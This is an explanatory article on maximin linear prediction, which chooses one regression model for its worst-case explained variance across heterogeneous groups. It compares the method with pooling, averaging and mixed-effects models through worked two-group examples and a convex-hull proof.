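# Maximin linear prediction: one linear model chosen for its worst-case performance across groups of data

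## The problem of one linear model for varied data

Maximin linear prediction fits a single linear model to data from several groups, such as hospitals, countries or periods of time, when the relation between predictors and outcome differs from group to group. It judges each candidate model by its performance in the group where it does worst, and selects the model that does best by this measure. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015) proposed the method in *Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data* for large data sets whose observations don't all follow the same distribution.

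A regression line predicts an outcome by multiplying one predictor by a slope. A linear model can use several predictors. It multiplies each by its own slope, called a coefficient, and adds the products. Least squares, the usual way to choose the coefficients, minimizes the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. This approach assumes that one set of coefficients applies to all the data.

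### Why large data sets are seldom uniform

A large data set is difficult to fit with one linear model when its observations follow different laws. If they all followed the same law, Meinshausen and Bühlmann point out, a random sample of some tens of thousands would do for most practical purposes. But data sets usually become large because somebody recorded for a long time or merged many sources, and those are the circumstances in which the law changes. Hospital records, a typical case, come from many institutions over many periods, as Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024) mention in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*. Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2018), in *Magging*, call many large data sets "inherently inhomogeneous".

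An example from finance shows how little a large sample helps when the data are varied. Meinshausen and Bühlmann took ten years of minute-by-minute prices for twelve financial futures and forecast the next minute's return on the Euro–Dollar exchange rate from the previous five minutes of returns on all twelve, 60 predictors in all. They fitted the model by least squares to the first two-thirds of the record. The forecasts worked very well at the start of the training period, then got worse, and were much worse on the remaining third. With more than half a million observations for 60 coefficients, there should have been almost no overfitting. The model had instead fitted a strong relation in the early months that did not last.

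*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives some figures on how common such changes are. When a model is used in a new place or year, the predictors may have a different distribution (covariate shift), or the outcome may relate differently to the same predictors. Using five tables of US census and traffic data, the study trained classifiers on one source, tested them on another, and examined 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87.2% of those pairs, the changed relation accounted for over half of the loss. Because the study selected these pairs for their large losses, the figure does not describe transfers in general. The study also found that on several standard benchmarks that compare the largest demographic group with the smallest, a model trained on the largest group was close to the best possible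 on the smallest, so separate group labels do not prove that the groups differ.

When the relation does change, analysts often suspect a missing variable. Liu and colleagues trained boosted decision trees to predict high incomes in California. The model's accuracy was 81.7% there and 71.4% in Puerto Rico, and they attribute 89% of the drop to a change in the relation between the predictors and income. When they added one more census variable, on the ability to speak English, the drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. So whether two places have the same relation depends partly on which variables the analyst measured.

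### Why anyone would still want one model

Fitting a separate model to each group works only if whoever makes the prediction knows which group the new case belongs to, and the training data include that group. Often nobody knows the group, since a market regime, for example, tends to be identified only after it has ended. The new case may also come from a new group, as when a risk score built on data from ten hospitals is used at an eleventh. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in a general setting, with training data from several known environments and test data from environments that may match none of them.

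A statistician could instead model the variation itself. In a classical mixture model, each observation belongs to one of several hidden classes, and the statistician infers which one. In a varying-coefficient model, the coefficients change smoothly, usually with time. Meinshausen and Bühlmann object that these models require a lot of computation on large data, with no assurance that the inference will succeed, and that they return more than many users need. *Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2015) repeats both objections for problems with many groups or many predictors. The second objection depends on the purpose, since an economist who studies how a market changed wants the whole history of the coefficients, while a forecaster may be content with one coefficient vector that never performs badly.

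When the relation differs between places, Liu and colleagues observe, a model may have to do worse in some places to do well in another, so no single vector can be best everywhere. They also found that a small amount of data from the new place helps a great deal. An analyst who can obtain such data, or measure the missing variable, should probably do that first. The case for one model is strongest where neither is possible, but the analyst must still choose which model to use. The default is to fit all the data together, though *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights* (2026) notes that this often tilts the result towards the dominant sources.

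### A model in which the coefficients vary

To compare the candidates one needs a description of varied data that is precise and still loose enough to cover the cases above. Meinshausen and Bühlmann use this one:

Y_i = X_i B_i + noise_i, with B_i drawn from F_B.

Y_i is the outcome of observation i, X_i is the row of its p predictors, and B_i is a column of p coefficients. Ordinary regression uses the same coefficients for every observation, but here each observation may have its own, drawn from an unknown distribution F_B. F is the support of F_B, the set of values the coefficients can take.

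The B_i need not be independent of one another, and this is what gives the model its reach:

- **Known groups.** Every observation in group g has the same coefficients b_g. *Soft Maximin Estimation for Heterogeneous Data* (2018) starts from the same grouped model and lets the b_g be either fixed or random.
- **Drift.** Neighbouring observations have similar coefficients, so the relation changes gradually. No true groups exist in this case, only an ordering.
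- **Jumps.** The coefficients can take J values. The first observation gets one of them at random. Each later observation keeps its predecessor's coefficients with probability 1 − δ, and with probability δ it gets a fresh draw from the J values. With δ = 0.001 a fresh draw comes about once in a thousand observations.
- **Contamination.** The coefficients equal some b* with probability 1 − ε and are otherwise arbitrary. The outliers here are observations that obey a different relation, which is not the same thing as observations with a wild error in Y.

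The data may also contain groups that nobody recorded. The analyst then has to construct groups, and a section below covers how.

The model assumes that the noise is uncorrelated with the predictors, that the coefficients are independent of the predictors, and that the outcome has mean zero. Subtracting the outcome's mean ensures the last of these; where the groups have different means, Mo and colleagues subtract each group's own. The strongest assumption is that the predictors have the same distribution for every observation, so that all the variation is in the coefficients. Data from two hospitals with different patients violate this assumption. Meinshausen and Bühlmann thought that a shift in the predictors "could conceivably be handled in a very similar manner", and later authors, including Freni and colleagues, allow for it explicitly.

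The true relation within a group need not be linear, because Mo and colleagues define the group coefficients b_g as the least-squares coefficients within that group. If the relation is a curve, b_g describes the best-fitting straight line over the predictor values found in the group. Two groups on the same curve can therefore have different b_g merely because their predictors cover different ranges.

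### How well one vector serves a group

Let β be a candidate for the single coefficient vector and b the true coefficients of some group. Two averages over the group measure how well β does, and both depend on the predictors only through their second-moment matrix Σ = E(X′X). The entry in row j and column k of Σ is the average product of predictors j and k. If the predictors have mean zero, the diagonal entries are their variances and the other entries are their covariances.

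The first measure is the mean squared error. Since Y − Xβ = X(b − β) + noise, and the noise is uncorrelated with X,

E(Y − Xβ)² = (b − β)′Σ(b − β) + σ²,

where σ² is the noise variance in the group. No choice of β can touch the second term.

The second measure is the explained variance: the mean squared outcome minus the mean squared error, or in other words the improvement over always predicting zero. The mean squared outcome is b′Σb + σ². If one subtracts the error, written out in full, both σ² and b′Σb cancel, and what remains is

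V(β,b) = 2β′Σb − β′Σβ.

With a single predictor of variance 1, V is β(2b − β). Suppose b = 1. Then β = 1 explains a variance of 1, which is the most possible, and β = 0.5 still explains 0.75. But β = 2 explains nothing, and β = 3 gives −3, which is much worse than using no model. A coefficient with the wrong sign always gives a negative value. A coefficient with the right sign that is too close to zero explains less variance than it could but is still better than no model, whereas one that is too far from zero can be worse than no model. V is measured in squared units of the outcome, unlike the percentage that regression software reports as R².

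Within one group, the same β minimizes the mean squared error and maximizes the explained variance, because the two add up to the mean squared outcome, which doesn't depend on β. But the mean squared outcome differs between groups, so the group with the largest error need not be the one with the smallest explained variance, and choosing β to help one of these groups may not help the other. Much of the difference between maximin prediction and its rivals comes from this mismatch.

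### The convex hull of the group coefficients

The convex hull of the group coefficients is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that sum to one. With two predictors, each group's coefficient vector can be pictured as a pin on a board, with the first coefficient running across and the second running up. The hull is everything on or inside a rubber band stretched around the pins. Two pins give a line segment, three usually give a triangle, and adding a pin inside the band doesn't change the hull.

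The convex hull of the group coefficients matters because new data may mix the groups. If half the observations in a new batch come from one group and half from another, and Σ is the same in both, the best linear model for the batch has coefficients halfway between those of the two groups. For a fixed β, the explained variance V is linear in b, so its value at a weighted average of group coefficients is the same weighted average of its values in the groups. A β with explained variance of at least 1 in every group therefore has explained variance of at least 1 at every point of the hull.

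### Judging a decision by its worst outcome

Abraham Wald introduced the idea of ranking choices by their worst case into statistics. In his theory, a statistician picks a rule for turning data into decisions, and each rule has a risk, meaning its expected loss, which depends on an unknown state of the world. Averaging the risk over the possible states requires prior weights, and Wald doubted that such weights could have a firm meaning. The alternative was to choose the rule whose greatest risk is smallest. According to the University of St Andrews's biography of Wald, this principle already appears in his first paper on decision theory, though there is some disagreement about how much it owes to John von Neumann's work of 1928. With gains in place of losses, the "smallest maximum" becomes the "largest minimum", hence maximin. Suppose one model has explained variances of 6 and −1 in two groups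 and another has 2 and 1. The first has the higher average, 2.5 against 1.5, but the second is better by Wald's criterion because its worst case is 1 rather than −1. In the regression problem, β is the decision and b is the unknown state, as if an opponent could pick any b in F after seeing β. A rare coefficient vector therefore counts as much as a common one. Meinshausen and Bühlmann offer a milder version that replaces F with the smallest region that contains the coefficients with probability at least 1 − α.

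### A two-group example

The following sections apply each criterion to the same small example, which has two groups and two predictors. In both groups, the predictors are uncorrelated and have mean zero and variance 1, so Σ is the identity matrix and β′Σβ is the sum of the squared coefficients.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group coefficients | b1 = (2, 1) | b2 = (1, −1) |
| Share of the observations | 3/4 | 1/4 |
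| Noise variance | 1 | 2 |
| Variance of the outcome | 6 | 4 |

The last row adds the noise to the predictors' contribution, which is 2² + 1² = 5 in group 1 and 1² + (−1)² = 2 in group 2. The first predictor raises the outcome in both groups, but twice as steeply in group 1. The second raises it in group 1 and lowers it in group 2. On the board, the convex hull is the line segment from (2, 1) to (1, −1), which crosses the horizontal axis at (1.5, 0).

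## Fitting all the data together

Pooled least squares ignores the groups and fits one model to all the observations. *Linear Regression* (2026), a paper on inference from clustered data, describes it as the most commonly used estimator for such data. In medicine, the CKD-EPI equation, a routine formula for kidney function, came from a linear regression on data pooled from ten studies (Zhang, Do and Lee, *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models*, 2026). The same paper cites a review of 50 multicentre studies of cardiovascular risk, 39 of which ignored the centres in their analysis.

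### The case for the average

Suppose the predictors have the same second-moment matrix Σ in every group. Let b̄ be the average of the group coefficients, weighted by each group's share of the observations. Because V(β,b) is linear in b, the average explained variance of a candidate β is V(β,b̄), which can be rearranged as

average explained variance = b̄′Σb̄ − (β − b̄)′Σ(β − b̄).

The term after the minus sign is never negative and is zero when β = b̄, so the pooled coefficients are b̄. Minimizing the average error gives the same vector, as Meinshausen and Bühlmann note, because the sum of the two measures, averaged over the groups, does not depend on β.

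In the two-group example, b̄ is ¾ × (2, 1) + ¼ × (1, −1) = (1.75, 0.5). It explains 3.31 of an average outcome variance of 5.5, more than any other single vector. If future cases will come from the two groups in the same three-to-one proportion, and the user cares about total error, b̄ is the right linear model. Moderate changes in the mixture do little harm, because the loss grows with the square of the change. If the share of group 1 fell from 75% to 65%, the best vector for the new mixture would explain only 0.05 more than b̄.

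Pooling needs no group labels, so wrong labels can't affect it, and every observation helps to estimate every coefficient. Kutta, Schumann and Dette (2025), in *Inference for Forecasting Accuracy*, compare pooling with fitting each group separately. With N groups of T observations each, the forecast error due to imprecise coefficients shrinks like 1/T with separate fits and like 1/(NT) with a single pooled fit. Pooling adds a bias when the slopes differ. But if they differ by no more than about 1/√T, the squared bias is of the same order as the sampling error of the separate fits, and pooling may still forecast better. They consider the usual tests for equal slopes a poor guide to whether to pool, because in a large panel these tests detect differences too small to matter for a forecast.

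Real forecasts partly support this. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Forecasting with panel data*, forecast house prices in 362 US metropolitan areas and 187 components of the consumer price index, refitting each model on the latest 60 observations. Compared with fitting a separate model to each series, pooling lowered the average squared error by 8% for house prices and 12% for consumer prices. A separate house-price model estimates five coefficients from 60 quarters, which by the usual approximation adds about a twelfth of the noise variance to its average squared error, and pooling removes almost all of this added error.

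But the pooled forecasts beat the separate ones in only 61% of the metropolitan areas and 44% of the consumer price components. Pooling made the forecasts worse for most price components but improved the average, so the minority must have gained more than the majority lost. Pooling was also the least accurate of the eight methods for 40% of the price components.

### What it costs the other group

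The pooled vector (1.75, 0.5) explains a variance of 4.69 in group 1, out of a possible 5, but −0.81 in group 2. Predicting zero every time would work better in group 2, because the pooled model has the wrong sign for the second predictor and almost twice the right slope for the first. If w is group 1's share of the data, the pooled model explains a variance of 2 − 5w² in group 2, which is negative once w exceeds about 63%.

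The losing observations can be a large share of the data. In an example from Meinshausen and Bühlmann, the two predictors are independent with variance 1. The first coefficient is always 1, and the second varies uniformly between −4 and 6. The pooled coefficients are (1, 1), and the variance they explain is twice an observation's second coefficient. This averages 2 but is negative for 40% of the observations.

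Such failures can occur even with unlimited data. The figures for the two-group example come from the true coefficients, so they contain no sampling error. More data bring the estimate closer to b̄ but do not change the distance from b̄ to b2. The square of that distance is 2.81, exactly the amount by which the pooled model falls short of the 2 that a linear model could explain in group 2. *Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) expresses this bias as a sum of the gaps between one group and each of the others, weighted by the others' shares. Pesaran and colleagues prove that the resulting forecast error remains even if both the number of series and their length go to infinity, which is why the exchange-rate model failed despite having half a million observations.

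Data from new groups are more useful than more data from the old ones, at least for estimating the average. Suppose the group coefficients are random draws and the aim is to estimate their population mean. *Linear Regression* shows that when group sizes are unequal, pooled least squares is inconsistent unless the sum of the squared group sizes, divided by the square of the total sample size, tends to zero. In the example this ratio is 0.625, and it stays there if the same two groups supply more observations in the same proportion. Adding many new groups can bring it towards zero. The estimate then converges to the population mean, which may still suit some groups badly.

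When Σ differs between groups, the pooled fit weights each group's coefficients by a matrix that reflects both the group's number of observations and the spread of its predictors. *Heterogeneity-adaptive shrinkage estimation and inference for linear panel models* (Davis and Hector, 2026) writes out this form. With one predictor, a site that has a tenth of the observations, but where the predictor's standard deviation is ten times that at the other sites, receives about 92% of the weight. An analyst who reads the pooled slope as the slope of a typical patient could be badly misled.

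### Averaging and stacking the group fits

One could instead fit a model to each group separately and combine the results. For linear models, averaging the predictions is the same as averaging the coefficients, so this again gives one coefficient vector.

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, averages many fits with equal weight. In its original form, each fit uses a random sample drawn with replacement from all the data. Each sample contains the groups in roughly their original proportions, so every fit estimates b̄, and so does the average. Giving the two group fits equal weight instead yields (1.5, 0), which explains 3.75 in group 1 and 0.75 in group 2. But this improvement depends on how the data are divided. If group 1 had consisted of three hospitals, each as large as group 2, and group 2 had been a fourth, an equal average of the four hospital fits would have been (1.75, 0.5) again.

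Stacking chooses the weights that minimize the combined prediction's squared error over all observations. The analyst usually predicts each observation from fits that left it out, so that a fit doesn't gain weight by overfitting its own data. In the example, stacking selects weights of ¾ and ¼ and returns the pooled vector. Bühlmann and Meinshausen accept that both methods can outperform the best of the fits they combine when the data follow a single law. When the data are varied, however, they see no good reason to give every fit the same weight, as bagging does, or to count every observation equally in the error, as stacking does. They propose magging, which combines the fits by a different rule.

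Equal averaging can be better than pooling when the aim is a low expected error in a new study drawn from the same population. *Merging versus Ensembling in Multi-Study Machine Learning* (Guan, Parmigiani and Patil, 2019) compares the two when the coefficients vary randomly between studies. Pooling has the lower expected error while the variation is small, because it estimates the coefficients more precisely. Beyond a transition point, averaging has the lower error, because pooling lets a few studies with widely spread predictors dominate. For one normally distributed predictor of variance v and many studies of n observations each, the transition comes when the variance of the slopes reaches σ²/((n − 2)v), where σ² is the noise variance. With σ² = v = 1 and n = 102, this is 0.01, a standard deviation of only 0.1 between slopes. Both methods estimate an average, however, and neither takes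 account of performance in the worst study.

### Modelling the variation

An analyst can also keep the differences between groups and predict each case with coefficients suited to it. The simplest way is a separate model per group. With enough data its explained variance is the highest that any linear model can reach in each group:

| | Coefficients | Group 1 | Group 2 | All observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
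| Pooled least squares | (1.75, 0.5) | 4.69 | −0.81 | 3.31 |
| Equal average of the group fits | (1.5, 0) | 3.75 | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| Separate model per group | each group's own | 5.00 | 2.00 | 4.25 |

Fitting each group separately gives poor estimates for groups with few observations. Shrinkage reduces this problem by moving each group's fit part of the way towards a common centre. In the classical version with one slope, the group's own estimate gets weight τ²/(τ² + s²) and the centre gets the rest, where τ² is the variance of the true slopes between groups and s² is the sampling variance of the group's estimate. If τ² is 0.04 and s² is 0.01, the weights are 80% and 20%. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, regard such partial pooling as the usual remedy, since neither a single common fit nor separate fits are adequate in general.

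In the price forecasts of Pesaran and colleagues, a version of this method known as empirical Bayes beat the separate models in 94% of the metropolitan areas and 98% of the consumer price series, and it was almost never the worst method for any series. This is strong evidence against both extremes when the forecaster knows which series a case belongs to and has that series' history. Davis and Hector prove that the right amount of shrinkage always gives a lower expected squared error in the coefficients than separate fits do, but they find that a common way of choosing the amount from the data shrinks too much on average and often does worse than no shrinkage.

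Varying-coefficient models suit relations that drift. A forecaster can use the latest estimated coefficients. Refitting on the last 60 observations is a crude version of the same idea. If the drift is slow and outcomes arrive promptly, I expect this approach to beat any fixed coefficient vector, which has to fit old conditions as well as new ones. After a sudden jump, the estimates are out of date until enough new outcomes arrive.

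Mixture models are used when nobody recorded which group each observation belongs to. A common fitting method starts from a guess at the lines, assigns each observation to the line that fits it best, refits each line to its observations, and repeats. Ghosh, Mazumdar and colleagues (2022) report in *On Learning Mixture of Linear Regressions in the Non-Realizable Setting* that finding the best set of lines is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in all cases, and that the result of this method depends heavily on the starting guess. A new case also arrives without a group label, so it is unclear which line should predict it. Ghosh and colleagues therefore let the model return a list with one prediction per line, and score the list by its best prediction. A list is reasonable for a search box that offers several completions, but less suitable for a hospital that needs one number.

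If both predictors equal 1 in the example, the list is 3 and 0. Combining these into one number, weighted by the groups' shares, gives 2.25, which is also the pooled model's prediction. So with no information about the group, the mixture model does no better than the pooled model in squared error. It does better when earlier outcomes reveal the group, as they can in a panel that follows the same people or firms over time. *Inference methods for unit-specific coefficients in panel data models* (2026) treats this case. Units in the same hidden group share their coefficients, so pooling within the group makes the estimates more precise, provided the analyst can work out which units belong to it.

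A mixed-effects model splits the coefficients into fixed effects, which all groups share, and random effects, which are each group's departures from the fixed effects and follow a distribution with mean zero. For a known group, the model estimates the departure and uses it to predict, much as shrinkage does. A new group has no outcomes from which to estimate a departure, so the model sets the departure to zero and predicts from the fixed effects alone, which again gives one linear model. *Neural Generalized Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) notes that this prediction is the best available under the classical model.

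A mixed model may be better than the pooled fit. When the groups are large and all the slopes can vary, it weights the groups almost equally whatever their sizes, so its fit is close to the equal average in the table. Zhang and colleagues divide the error in a new group into three parts: imprecise fixed effects, variation between groups, and noise. Only the first differs between the mixed model and pooled least squares. In their simulations with 200 observations in ten equal groups whose intercepts varied, the mixed model's advantage grew from about 1% with three predictors to 17% with 50. They also predicted the length of stay in intensive care, training on ten hospitals and testing on 20 others. The mixed model's error was 5% lower in the new hospitals, and 10% lower for further patients in the training hospitals. They chose hospitals with unusual average stays, where they expected the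 method to help most, so the usual gain is probably smaller. In a new hospital far from the average, the mixed model's error still includes all the between-hospital variation, which only information about that hospital could reduce.

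## Maximising the smallest explained variance

Pooling, averaging and mixed-effects models all aim at good average performance. The maximin model is instead the single vector whose smallest explained variance over the groups is as large as possible:

maximin model = the β that maximizes the minimum over groups of V(β,b_g), where V(β,b) = 2β′Σb − β′Σβ.

If the coefficients have a continuous distribution, the minimum runs over every value in its support F.

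### The case for the criterion

Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommend the maximin model when an adversary picks the coefficients that the model will face, or when the analyst doesn't expect future coefficients to have the same distribution as past ones. In both situations, the groups' shares of the training data are a poor guide to the future. The criterion doesn't depend on these shares or on the noise variances.

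They also defend using a constant zero prediction as the baseline, since most users would at least like to avoid doing worse than that. Because β = 0 explains zero variance in every group, the largest achievable minimum can't be negative. So with enough data to estimate the group coefficients accurately, the maximin model never does worse than predicting zero in any training group. Pooled least squares doesn't have this guarantee, and in the two-group example its explained variance in group 2 is −0.81.

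The exchange-rate data offer some empirical support. Least squares had fitted the early months and failed later. For the maximin fit, Meinshausen and Bühlmann cut the training period "rather arbitrarily" into three consecutive blocks of equal length and maximized the smallest explained variance among them. The maximin forecasts performed much more evenly over the training period, and about as well on the final third of the record as in training. But the evidence comes from one series with one split, and it is a graph of the running sum of outcome times forecast. Each model's forecasts were rescaled to a mean square of 1, so the graph can't show whether they were too large or too small.

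### The closest point to zero

Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that if Σ has full rank, meaning that no predictor is an exact linear combination of the others, the maximin model is the point in the convex hull of the group coefficients closest to zero. Here the squared distance of a vector γ from zero is γ′Σγ, which equals the mean square of the predictions Xγ.

Call the hull H and its closest point m. The proof has four steps.

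1. Because V(β,b) is linear in b, its value at any point of H is a weighted average of its values in the groups. The minimum over the groups therefore equals the minimum over H.
2. Take any b in H and go a fraction ν of the way from m to b. Since H is convex, the point m + ν(b − m) is still in H, so it is no closer to zero than m. Written out, this says m′Σm + 2ν m′Σ(b − m) + ν²(b − m)′Σ(b − m) ≥ m′Σm. Subtract m′Σm from both sides, divide by ν and let ν shrink to zero. What remains is the minimum-norm inequality, m′Σ(b − m) ≥ 0, or equivalently m′Σb ≥ m′Σm.
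3. It follows that V(m,b) = 2m′Σb − m′Σm is at least m′Σm for every b in H. So m guarantees an explained variance of m′Σm.
4. No other vector guarantees as much. The point m belongs to H, so the adversary may choose b = m. Against this choice, a candidate β explains m′Σm − (β − m)′Σ(β − m), which is less than m′Σm unless β = m.

The guaranteed explained variance, m′Σm, is also the mean square of the model's predictions. It can't exceed the variance the predictors explain in the group where they explain least, because that group's coefficient vector is in the hull. One hospital with badly measured predictors therefore limits the guarantee for all the others. Mo and colleagues avoid this with a different criterion, which compares the model in each group with the best model for that group.

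For two groups, Guo (2020), in *Transfer Learning with Multi-source Data*, gives the weights explicitly. Group 1 receives

w = (b2′Σb2 − b1′Σb2) / (b1′Σb1 + b2′Σb2 − 2b1′Σb2),

or 0 if this is negative and 1 if it exceeds 1. In the example, b1 = (2, 1) and b2 = (1, −1), so w is (2 − 1)/(5 + 2 − 2) = 0.2. The maximin model is 0.2 × (2, 1) + 0.8 × (1, −1) = (1.2, −0.6), and it explains a variance of 1.8 in both groups.

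The maximin model explains 2.61 more variance than the pooled model in group 2 and 2.89 less in group 1. Group 1 has three-quarters of the observations, so the average explained variance falls from 3.31 to 1.8. That is a large loss if future data resemble the past. The maximin model has the higher average only if group 1's share of new cases drops below 47.5%.

The maximin model does not always explain the same amount of variance in both groups. If the second predictor had a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, the formula for w would give a negative number, so the maximin model would be group 2's vector, (1, −1). It would explain a variance of 1.25 in group 2 and 2.25 in group 1. The maximin model therefore depends on the variances of the predictors as well as on the coefficients.

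In Meinshausen and Bühlmann's earlier example, the coefficients are (1, η), with η uniform between −4 and 6. The hull is the vertical segment from (1, −4) to (1, 6), and its closest point to zero is (1, 0). A direct calculation confirms this. The explained variance of a candidate (1, t) is 1 + 2tη − t². If t is positive, the worst case is η = −4, where the explained variance is 1 − 8t − t². If t is negative, the worst case is η = 6, where it is 1 + 12t − t². Both are below 1, the value at t = 0, so t = 0 is best.

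The maximin model (1, 0) has an explained variance of 1 for every value of η. The pooled model (1, 1) has an explained variance of 2η, which averages 2 but ranges from −8 to 12. It beats the maximin model whenever η exceeds 0.5, which happens for 55% of the observations. The pooled model therefore suits a user who wants the better result for most observations, while the maximin model suits one who could not tolerate a result of −8.

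In this example, the maximin model drops the coefficient that varies in sign. In the two-group example, the second coefficient also varies in sign, from 1 in one group to −1 in the other, but the maximin model sets it to −0.6.

### Predictions that are never too large

The minimum-norm inequality leads to a second description of the maximin model. In a group with coefficients b, the model predicts Xm and misses the part of the signal X(b − m). The average product of the two is m′Σ(b − m), which is never negative. Meinshausen and Bühlmann show that among all vectors whose predictions are not negatively correlated with the residuals in any group, the maximin model has the predictions with the largest mean square.

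Let β be any vector that meets the condition. The condition then holds at every point of the hull, including m, so β′Σm ≥ β′Σβ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, β′Σm is at most the product of the lengths of β and m. So β can't be longer than m, and it has the same length only if it equals m.

If a group's predictions are negatively correlated with their residuals, they are too large in magnitude, and shrinking them all slightly would reduce the error. This happens with the pooled model in group 2, where the average product of prediction and residual is −2.06. Regressing the outcome on the pooled predictions in that group gives a slope of 0.38, so the predictions are more than twice as large as they should be. For the maximin model, the slope is exactly 1 in both groups. In general it is at least 1 in every group, so the maximin model doesn't exaggerate a relation, though it may understate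 one.

### What happens when a group joins

Suppose a new group with coefficients b_new joins the data. The old maximin model m stays the closest point to zero exactly when m′Σb_new ≥ m′Σm. The vectors that satisfy this form a half-space, which is everything on or beyond a flat boundary through m, as seen from zero. In the two-group example, the condition for a new vector (x, y) is 2x − y ≥ 3, and the boundary is the line through the two existing groups' coefficient vectors.

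Adding a group at (10, 10) leaves the model unchanged, since 20 − 10 = 10 satisfies the condition. Adding a group at (1, 1), which doesn't satisfy it, turns the hull into a triangle whose closest point to zero is (1, 0), and the guarantee falls from 1.8 to 1. Group 1's explained variance rises from 1.8 to 3, however, because the model's second coefficient no longer has the wrong sign for that group.

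A hull enlarged by a new group still contains all the old points, so its closest point to zero is either the old one or a closer one. Bühlmann and Meinshausen conclude that no new coefficient vector, however extreme, can push the maximin model away from zero. If 1% of the data came from a group with coefficients (1000, 1000), the maximin model would still be (1.2, −0.6), but the pooled coefficients would move from (1.75, 0.5) to about (11.7, 10.5), and the pooled model's explained variance in group 1 would fall to about −180.

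This helps with contaminated data. If every outlying vector satisfies the half-space condition with the majority's coefficients b* in place of m, the maximin model is exactly b*. This robustness protects the existing groups but does little for the new one. In the group at (10, 10), the maximin model explains 10.2 of the 200 units of variance that a linear model could explain.

### When the whole model vanishes

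The robustness is one-sided, and this is the main objection to the criterion. Add a group at (−1, 0) to the original two. Then

0.2 × (2, 1) + 0.2 × (1, −1) + 0.6 × (−1, 0) = (0, 0),

so zero lies inside the hull. The closest point to zero is now zero itself, and the maximin model predicts nothing for anyone. A single group has wiped out a model that explained 1.8 in both of the others, and it does so however few observations it has.

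The maximin model is also β = 0 if the predictors have no relation to the outcome in the new group, so that its coefficients are (0, 0). The vector (0.12, −0.06), a tenth of the old maximin model, would have an explained variance of 0.34 in each of the original groups and −0.018 in this new one. Most users would accept that exchange, but β = 0 is still better under the maximin criterion because its worst case is 0 rather than −0.018.

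Meinshausen and Bühlmann reply that a vanishing model is a useful "warning sign" that an ordinary regression may mislead, since its predictions could be positively or negatively related to the outcome depending on which coefficients currently apply. The geometry supports a stronger claim. If zero is in the hull, every non-zero linear model does worse than no model in at least one group. This is because, for any β, some weighted average of the values β′Σb_g is zero, so at least one group has β′Σb_g ≤ 0. In that group, the explained variance of a non-zero β is at most −β′Σβ, which is negative. If zero is outside the hull, the maximin model has positive explained variance in every group. So with known coefficients, the maximin model vanishes exactly when no linear model has positive explained variance in every group.

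The warning is less reliable when the coefficients are estimated. Suppose there is one predictor, its true slope is 1 in each of 100 groups, and each group's estimate has a standard error of 0.5. About 2.3% of such estimates are negative, so the chance that at least one of the 100 is negative is about 90%. The estimated model would therefore usually be zero even though the groups don't differ.

When there are many predictors and few groups, the warning can fail to appear. Zero can be a weighted average of the group vectors only if those vectors are linearly dependent, which would be a coincidence when there are no more groups than predictors. The exchange-rate model, with 60 predictors and three blocks, was therefore very unlikely to be exactly zero. Instead, the guaranteed explained variance becomes small. For example, if each of G groups had a coefficient of 1 on a different predictor and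 0 on the rest, the maximin model would set those G coefficients to 1/G and explain a variance of only 1/G. The analyst then has to judge how small a guarantee is too small, because the criterion doesn't set a threshold.

### Protecting against fewer cases

Another option is Meinshausen and Bühlmann's milder version, in which the region F has to contain only a share 1 − α of the coefficients. Suppose the group at (−1, 0) supplies 4% of the observations. With α = 0.05, the region can leave that group out. The maximin model is then (1.2, −0.6) again, but its explained variance in the omitted group is −4.2.

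This rule omits rare coefficients, which aren't always the ones that cause trouble. In the original example, group 2 has a quarter of the observations. With α = 0.25 the region shrinks to group 1, and the model becomes (2, 1). Its explained variance in group 2 is −3, which is worse than the pooled model's −0.81. In the example with η uniform on [−4, 6], trimming 10% leaves the model at (1, 0), because any interval that holds 90% of the values still contains zero. A small α helps when a few odd observations cause the trouble and the analyst is willing to disregard them.

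One can also limit the mixtures. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, concede that protecting against the whole hull can make predictions too cautious. They let the user confine the mixture weights to a smaller convex set, for example the weights within some distance of a prior guess. They prove that the solution is then the point closest to zero among the mixtures that remain, and that this also holds for non-linear models. Suppose the user believes that at most a fifth of any future batch will resemble the group at (−1, 0). The solution is (0.8, −0.4):

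| | Coefficients | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group at (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hull | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight of the new group at most 1/5 | (0.8, −0.4) | 1.6 | 1.6 | −2.4 |
| New group left out | (1.2, −0.6) | 1.8 | 1.8 | −4.2 |

With the limit of a fifth, the model guarantees an explained variance of 0.8 for every permitted mixture. This seems to me the best of the replies, because the user states which future mixtures the model covers. But the guarantee is for the batch as a whole. If all the patients at the next hospital are like those in the new group, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the model does much worse than no model. The user also needs a belief about future proportions, and not having one was one of the reasons for using a worst-case criterion.

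*Distributionally Robust Transfer Learning with Structurally Missing Covariates* (2026), on predicting outcomes of cardiac arrest across countries, also maximises the smallest explained variance. Its worst case is over a limited set of ways a missing predictor could depend on the observed ones.

Measuring improvement over some vector c instead of over zero can lead to the same collapse. This is the original problem with every coefficient vector shifted by c, so the solution is the hull point closest to c. If c lies inside the hull, as the pooled vector always does when Σ is the same in all groups, the solution is c itself. Meinshausen and Bühlmann call this case trivial, since no model can improve on such a baseline in every group. The collapse to zero is the case c = 0, where the baseline is the constant prediction.

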